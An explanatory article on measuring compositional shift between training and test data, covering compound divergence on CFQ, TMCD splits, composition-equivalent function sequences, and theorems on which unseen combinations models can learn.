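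Labels from one shifted dataset may not show how well a model will do on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' accuracy on several test sets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, it found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy on one unfamiliar test set and its accuracy on the others.

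## New combinations of familiar parts

"The nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" combine the same words in different ways. A compositional shift is this kind of difference between whole datasets. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure such shifts without a ground cost. The method counts the parts and the combinations separately, then compares each set of counts between the training and test data.

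### Atoms and compounds

The Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) benchmark contains 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. Each question comes with a formal query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The model must translate the question into the query.

A program generated the questions and queries by applying 443 rules. The *atoms* are the individual rules, and the *compounds* are groups of rules that the program applied together. Roughly, the verb "directed" and the pattern "Who [verb] [film]?" are atoms, and "Who directed [film]?" is a compound. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?"

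Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test data. The *Chernoff coefficient* is

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

$C_\alpha$ is 1 if each share is the same in both datasets and 0 if the datasets have nothing in common. The divergence is $1-C_\alpha$. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$, which treats the training and test data alike. For compounds they set $\alpha=0.1$, so that the divergence depends mostly on whether a test compound occurs in training at all. Cutting a compound's training share to a thousandth only halves its term in the sum, but removing the compound from training makes the term zero.

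Both measures are f-divergences with $\phi(s)=1-s^{1-\alpha}$, so neither depends on how far apart two different compounds are. This matters less here than for raw photographs, because the same rules recur in thousands of questions.

Keysers and colleagues then looked for ways to divide CFQ that keep the atoms familiar and make the compounds as new as possible. Their algorithm starts with an empty training set and an empty test set and adds one question at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. The resulting *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.70. A random split scores 0 on both. Training on short queries and testing on long ones, an older way to test for compositional generalization, gives a compound divergence of only 0.18.

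### Red squares and blue circles

In the earlier example, the training data are half red squares and half blue circles, and the test data are half red circles and half blue squares. The atoms are the two colours and the two shapes. Each makes up a quarter of the atoms in both datasets, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination of colour and shape occurs in both datasets, so the compound divergence is 1.

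To compute a Wasserstein distance, we can code red as 0 and blue as 1, and square as 0 and circle as 1, with the sum of the absolute differences in each feature as the ground cost. Every training image then differs from every test image in exactly one feature, so every transport plan has cost 1 and $W_1=1$. Adding brightness as a third feature lets us compare this shift with one that makes every training image one unit brighter.

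| Shift | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | $W_1$ | Sum of $W_1$ for each feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit brighter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$W_1$ cannot distinguish the two shifts. Comparing one feature at a time, as DataEval's drift detector does, is worse, because it detects the change in brightness but misses the new combinations completely.

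The new combinations could make a model fail completely or have no effect on it, depending on which features it uses. Suppose the task is to name the colour. Colour and shape always go together in training, so a model could get every training image right by using the shape, but it would then get every test image wrong. A model that used the colour would make no mistakes. Compound divergence shows that the test data could expose such a shortcut, but not whether the model relies on it.

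CLEVR-CoGenT, an established benchmark described in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), has nearly this design. Its computer-generated scenes pair colours and shapes differently in training and test, except that spheres can have any colour in both.

### Missing from training or missing from the test

Compound divergence depends on which dataset is the training set. Suppose the test data contain four equally common compounds and the training data contain only two of them, also equally common. The compound divergence is

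$$1-2\,(0.5^{0.1}\times0.25^{0.9})\approx0.46.$$

If the training data contain all four and the test data only two, it is

$$1-2\,(0.25^{0.1}\times0.5^{0.9})\approx0.07.$$

This makes sense, since learning combinations that never appear again does a model little harm, but it has to generalize to the ones missing from its training data. $W_1$ is the same in both directions. For example, it is 0.5 if the four compounds are the coloured shapes and the two are red squares and blue circles.

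More generally, if training covers a fraction $f$ of the test compounds, and compounds are equally frequent within each set, the divergence is $1-f^{0.9}$. By this formula, CFQ's divergence of 0.70 corresponds to training on about 26% of the test compounds.

### Accuracy on CFQ since 2019

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions. All three did almost perfectly on random splits but very badly on the MCD splits, where later systems did much better.

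| System | Random split | Average of the MCD splits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention (2019) | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer (2019) | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer (2019) | 98.0% | 18.9% |
| T5-3B, a pretrained language model (2021) | – | 49.5% |
| LeAR, a specialised architecture (2021) | – | 90.9% |
| Codex with step-by-step prompting (2022) | – | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning (2026) | – | 81.1% |
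| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning with partial credit (2026) | – | 83.9% |

The 2019 networks' accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in the length of questions and queries explained 11% to 22%. The most common mistake was leaving out part of the query. For a question about a "female Spanish film producer", for example, the best network left out "female". The networks also did poorly on MCD splits of SCAN, a simpler benchmark in which networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They scored between 1% and 6% on these splits, compared with close to 100% on a random split.

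The 95% result comes from Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. They prompted Codex, a language model trained on code, to break each question into simpler ones and translate those first. For each question, they also chose 4 to 35 worked examples to give it from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training data. On a sample of 500 questions, ordinary prompting with worked examples scored 80.8% and the new method scored 94.4%. Codex may have seen some of the test data before, but Drozdov and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because ordinary prompting did worse and the simpler questions were new.

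*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods with nearly perfect scores on such benchmarks need extra generated data or special architectures that nobody has shown to work at scale. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, instead used ordinary language models and added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its finished output. One version gave a reward only when the whole output was right, while the other gave partial credit for correct parts and structure. They did about equally well, bringing Llama's average on the MCD splits to 83.1% and 83.9% respectively. Both made the models less likely to repeat fragments that were common in training. On the third MCD split, partial credit raised Llama's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.4% with one attempt. With ten attempts, though, Llama scored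 83.6% with partial credit and 83.3% without it, so the reward mostly made the model more likely to pick an answer it could already produce.

These models were still only 12% to 23% accurate when SCAN's test commands needed longer outputs than any in training. But both models Fu and Liu tested are small and date from 2024. Codex scored 95% on CFQ in 2022, so the best current models would probably do well on it.

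The MCD splits have not changed since 2019, and at the same compound divergence of 0.70, one system has reached 15% accuracy and another 95%. Compound divergence can help predict which of two splits will be harder for a given model, but it can't predict accuracy by itself.

### Human questions and kitchen videos

People don't write questions by applying a known list of rules, so Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, defined the atoms and compounds on the target program, the formal query that the model has to produce. In GeoQuery, a set of human-written questions about American geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. They called the resulting splits TMCD (target maximum compound divergence) and also made them for Spider, a set of questions about databases.

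| Dataset and split | Compound divergence | Test examples with an unseen atom | Accuracy of T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, standard | 0.03 | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 0.07 | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| GeoQuery, longer | 0.17 | 4.3% | 39.1% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 0.19 | 0% | 54.3% |
| Spider, random | 0.03 | 6.2% | 82.0% |
| Spider, new query templates | 0.08 | 30.3% | 59.2% |
| Spider, longer | 0.08 | 27.4% | 49.0% |
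| Spider, TMCD | 0.18 | 0% | 60.9% |

Compound divergence predicts accuracy less well here. On both datasets, the TMCD split has the highest divergence but isn't the hardest. This is partly because T5 rarely produced outputs much longer than the longest in its training data, a limit that has little to do with which compounds are new. Some of the other splits are also harder because they test atoms that never occur in training. Every atom in the TMCD splits occurs in training at least once, but one occurrence may not be enough. On GeoQuery, 53% of the errors involved an atom that occurred in only one training example.

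*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to videos of people working in their kitchens. The atoms are 97 classes of verbs and 300 classes of nouns, and a compound is a pairing such as "cut celery". A model receives three short clips with descriptions and must predict the description of the next clip. The best model's prediction was exactly right 9.5% of the time on the compositional split and 22.6% on a random split.

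The models had difficulty with more than new combinations. Repeating the most recently mentioned object predicted the next noun correctly 57% of the time, while the best model was correct 45% of the time. Some of the models had also learned from other data, which may have included the combinations that were meant to be new. Compound divergence compares the test data with only one training set, so it can overstate how unfamiliar the test is to pretrained models, including Codex.

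### New sequences that do the same job

A new combination can also give mostly the same outputs as one seen in training. Let the function *sort* put the letters of a string in alphabetical order, and let *shift* replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, with z becoming a. Suppose a model is trained on sort followed by shift and tested on shift followed by sort. Both orders turn "cab" into "bcd", and they give the same result for every string without a z. Such strings make up about 79% of random six-letter strings. The model could therefore do well on the test by repeating what it did in training, without having learned either function separately.

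In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call such sequences *composition equivalent*. They trained small transformers on some sequences of functions and tested them on others. *Direct* models learned to produce only the final output, while *step-by-step* models also learned to produce each intermediate result.

One set of functions consisted of six random letter substitutions, for which no two sequences of the same length have the same effect. Direct models scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The other set contained six string functions, including sort and shift, and direct models did much better on it. To find out why, Pruthi and colleagues linked any two sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs, then grouped sequences connected by a chain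 of links. Direct models scored 4% when the training and test data had no groups in common, and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

The result depends on how strictly one defines equivalence. If two sequences must agree on 95% of inputs to count as equivalent, many partial equivalents end up in different groups. The split meant to have no groups in common then contains many near-copies, and direct models score 84% on it.

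Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Llama3-8B to predict the output of real computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training data included different programs for the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this pattern. However, real programs differ in many other ways, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole improvement.

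Pruthi and colleagues' measure of agreement could also supply a ground cost. The share of inputs on which two sequences give different outputs satisfies the triangle inequality, so one can build a Wasserstein distance from it. Sort-then-shift and shift-then-sort would be about 0.21 apart, while two sequences of random substitutions would usually be almost 1 apart. Pruthi and colleagues don't try this, and it would work only where one can run both sequences.

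They also measured *module coverage*, which is how well the training data cover each function in the positions and pairings where the test uses it. For sequences of $k$ functions, with $T_j$ the function in position $j$, the positional part is

$$D_{\text{pos}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\bigr).$$

In the example with sort and shift, each function makes up half of both datasets, so the atom divergence is 0. But shift never comes first in training, so $D_{\text{pos}}$ is infinite. In the experiments, the accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell as $D_{\text{pos}}$ rose. Models can therefore make errors on a familiar function when it appears in an unfamiliar position.

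### Which unseen combinations a model can reach

Training images that show only red squares and blue circles don't determine whether the label "red" refers to the colour or the shape. One more group of images would settle the question. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem that identifies which unseen groups a model can learn from a given set of training groups.

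Write each group as four numbers that record whether it is red, blue, square and circular. If the training data also contain red circles, then

$$\underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{blue square}}=\underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{blue circle}}-\underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{red circle}}+\underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{red square}}.$$

The *discrete affine hull* of the training groups is the set of all groups one can make this way with coefficients that add up to 1. The hull of red squares and blue circles contains no other groups, but including red circles in the training groups adds blue squares to the hull.

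The theorem assumes that each attribute makes its own separate contribution to the log probability of an image $x$:

$$\log p(x\mid\text{colour},\text{shape})=-E_1(x,\text{colour})-E_2(x,\text{shape})-\text{constant}.$$

The log probabilities for blue squares are then the same sum and difference of the three known ones, apart from a constant, which is fixed because probabilities must add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that generalization beyond the hull is impossible in this setting. Their training method based on the theorem was more robust on benchmark datasets than earlier methods designed for changes in the mix of groups.

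With two attributes, the hull contains a new pairing exactly when a chain of known pairings connects its two values. CLEVR-CoGenT's spheres provide such chains. If red cubes are missing from training, one can reach them from red spheres, blue spheres and blue cubes, at least if each object appears alone. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to reach the other 81. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly concludes that two combinations for each value, or 20 out of 100, are enough for networks whose embeddings are sums of one component per attribute.

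None of the distances reflects this. Suppose the test data are all blue squares. Adding red circles to the training data, so that all three training groups are equally common, makes the blue squares learnable. But it raises $W_1$ from 1 to 4/3, because red circles differ from blue squares in both features. The atom divergence also rises, from 0.29 to 0.42, and the compound divergence stays at 1.

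The theorem's assumption can fail when attributes interact. A wet road at night reflects headlights, and you couldn't work out those reflections by adding and subtracting pictures of wet roads by day, dry roads by day and dry roads at night. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a condition that allows for some interactions. It treats an image as generated by hidden variables, each with its own direct causes. A new combination is learnable if, for each hidden variable, some training combination covers the values its direct causes can take. The training data would cover the reflections if it showed, say, wet pavements under street lamps.

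*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a similar result for reasoning in language models. A model can combine known steps in new ways if its training has covered each kind of junction between them. In the paper's experiments, models needed examples that combined skills, as well as practice on single skills, to solve problems with many layers.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, work in the opposite direction, assuming that a model succeeds on every unseen combination and asking what its embeddings must look like. They also assume that training on a different permitted set of combinations would leave the model's predictions unchanged. For yes-or-no concepts and a linear final layer, they prove that an image's embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing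 different concepts must move the embedding in directions at right angles to each other. The proof covers two kinds of permitted set. One contains just over half of all combinations (513 of 1,024 for ten concepts), and the other contains a starting combination plus one variation for each concept (11 of 1,024).

Uselis and colleagues found part of this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models. Models with more of it were more accurate on unseen combinations. But an embedding with this structure resembles the coding of the coloured shapes, where each feature has its own direction. So even on an ideal embedding, $W_1$ would not distinguish new combinations from a change of brightness.

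### Naming the parts

The main objection to compound divergence is that someone has to name the atoms and compounds before a program can count them. In the coloured-shapes example, the same images give different results depending on that choice. Naming the colours and shapes as atoms gives an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1. Treating "red square" as a single atom gives an atom divergence of 1, so the test seems to contain entirely new parts. Naming only the colours gives no measured change.

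CFQ avoids the problem because the program that wrote the questions also recorded the rules. With natural data, the choice is often made for convenience. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) defines compounds as grammatical links between two words, citing mainly the extra computation that larger constructions would have required. It also leaves out the most common and the rarest words. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) counts only combinations of factors that matter for the task, so a small blue cube can count as new, while a new wall colour is ignored. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that deciding which factors are relevant depends on how well somebody understands the task.

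Researchers have tried to learn the parts from data instead. Shaw and colleagues start with one rule for each training example, which stores the input and its output. Their program then looks for general rules that replace stored ones and shorten the list. For example, it can learn from "walk thrice" and "jump thrice" that "X thrice" means doing X three times. On SCAN, this gave 100% accuracy on every split they tried. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, the learned rules produced an answer for only 44% of the questions, though 94% of those answers were right. On Spider, where the formal language is more complicated, the rules covered fewer than 2% of the questions on any split.

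Another possibility is to read the parts off a trained network. Compositional structure inside a network is not hard to find. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) reports that even a network with random weights preserves the structure of its inputs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) consistently finds compositional encoding in trained networks, but notes that such networks often fail on new combinations. For example, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. One explanation it offers is that networks may develop compositional representations only for the combinations in their training data. If so, the parts read off a network could describe its training data well and still be a poor guide to new combinations.
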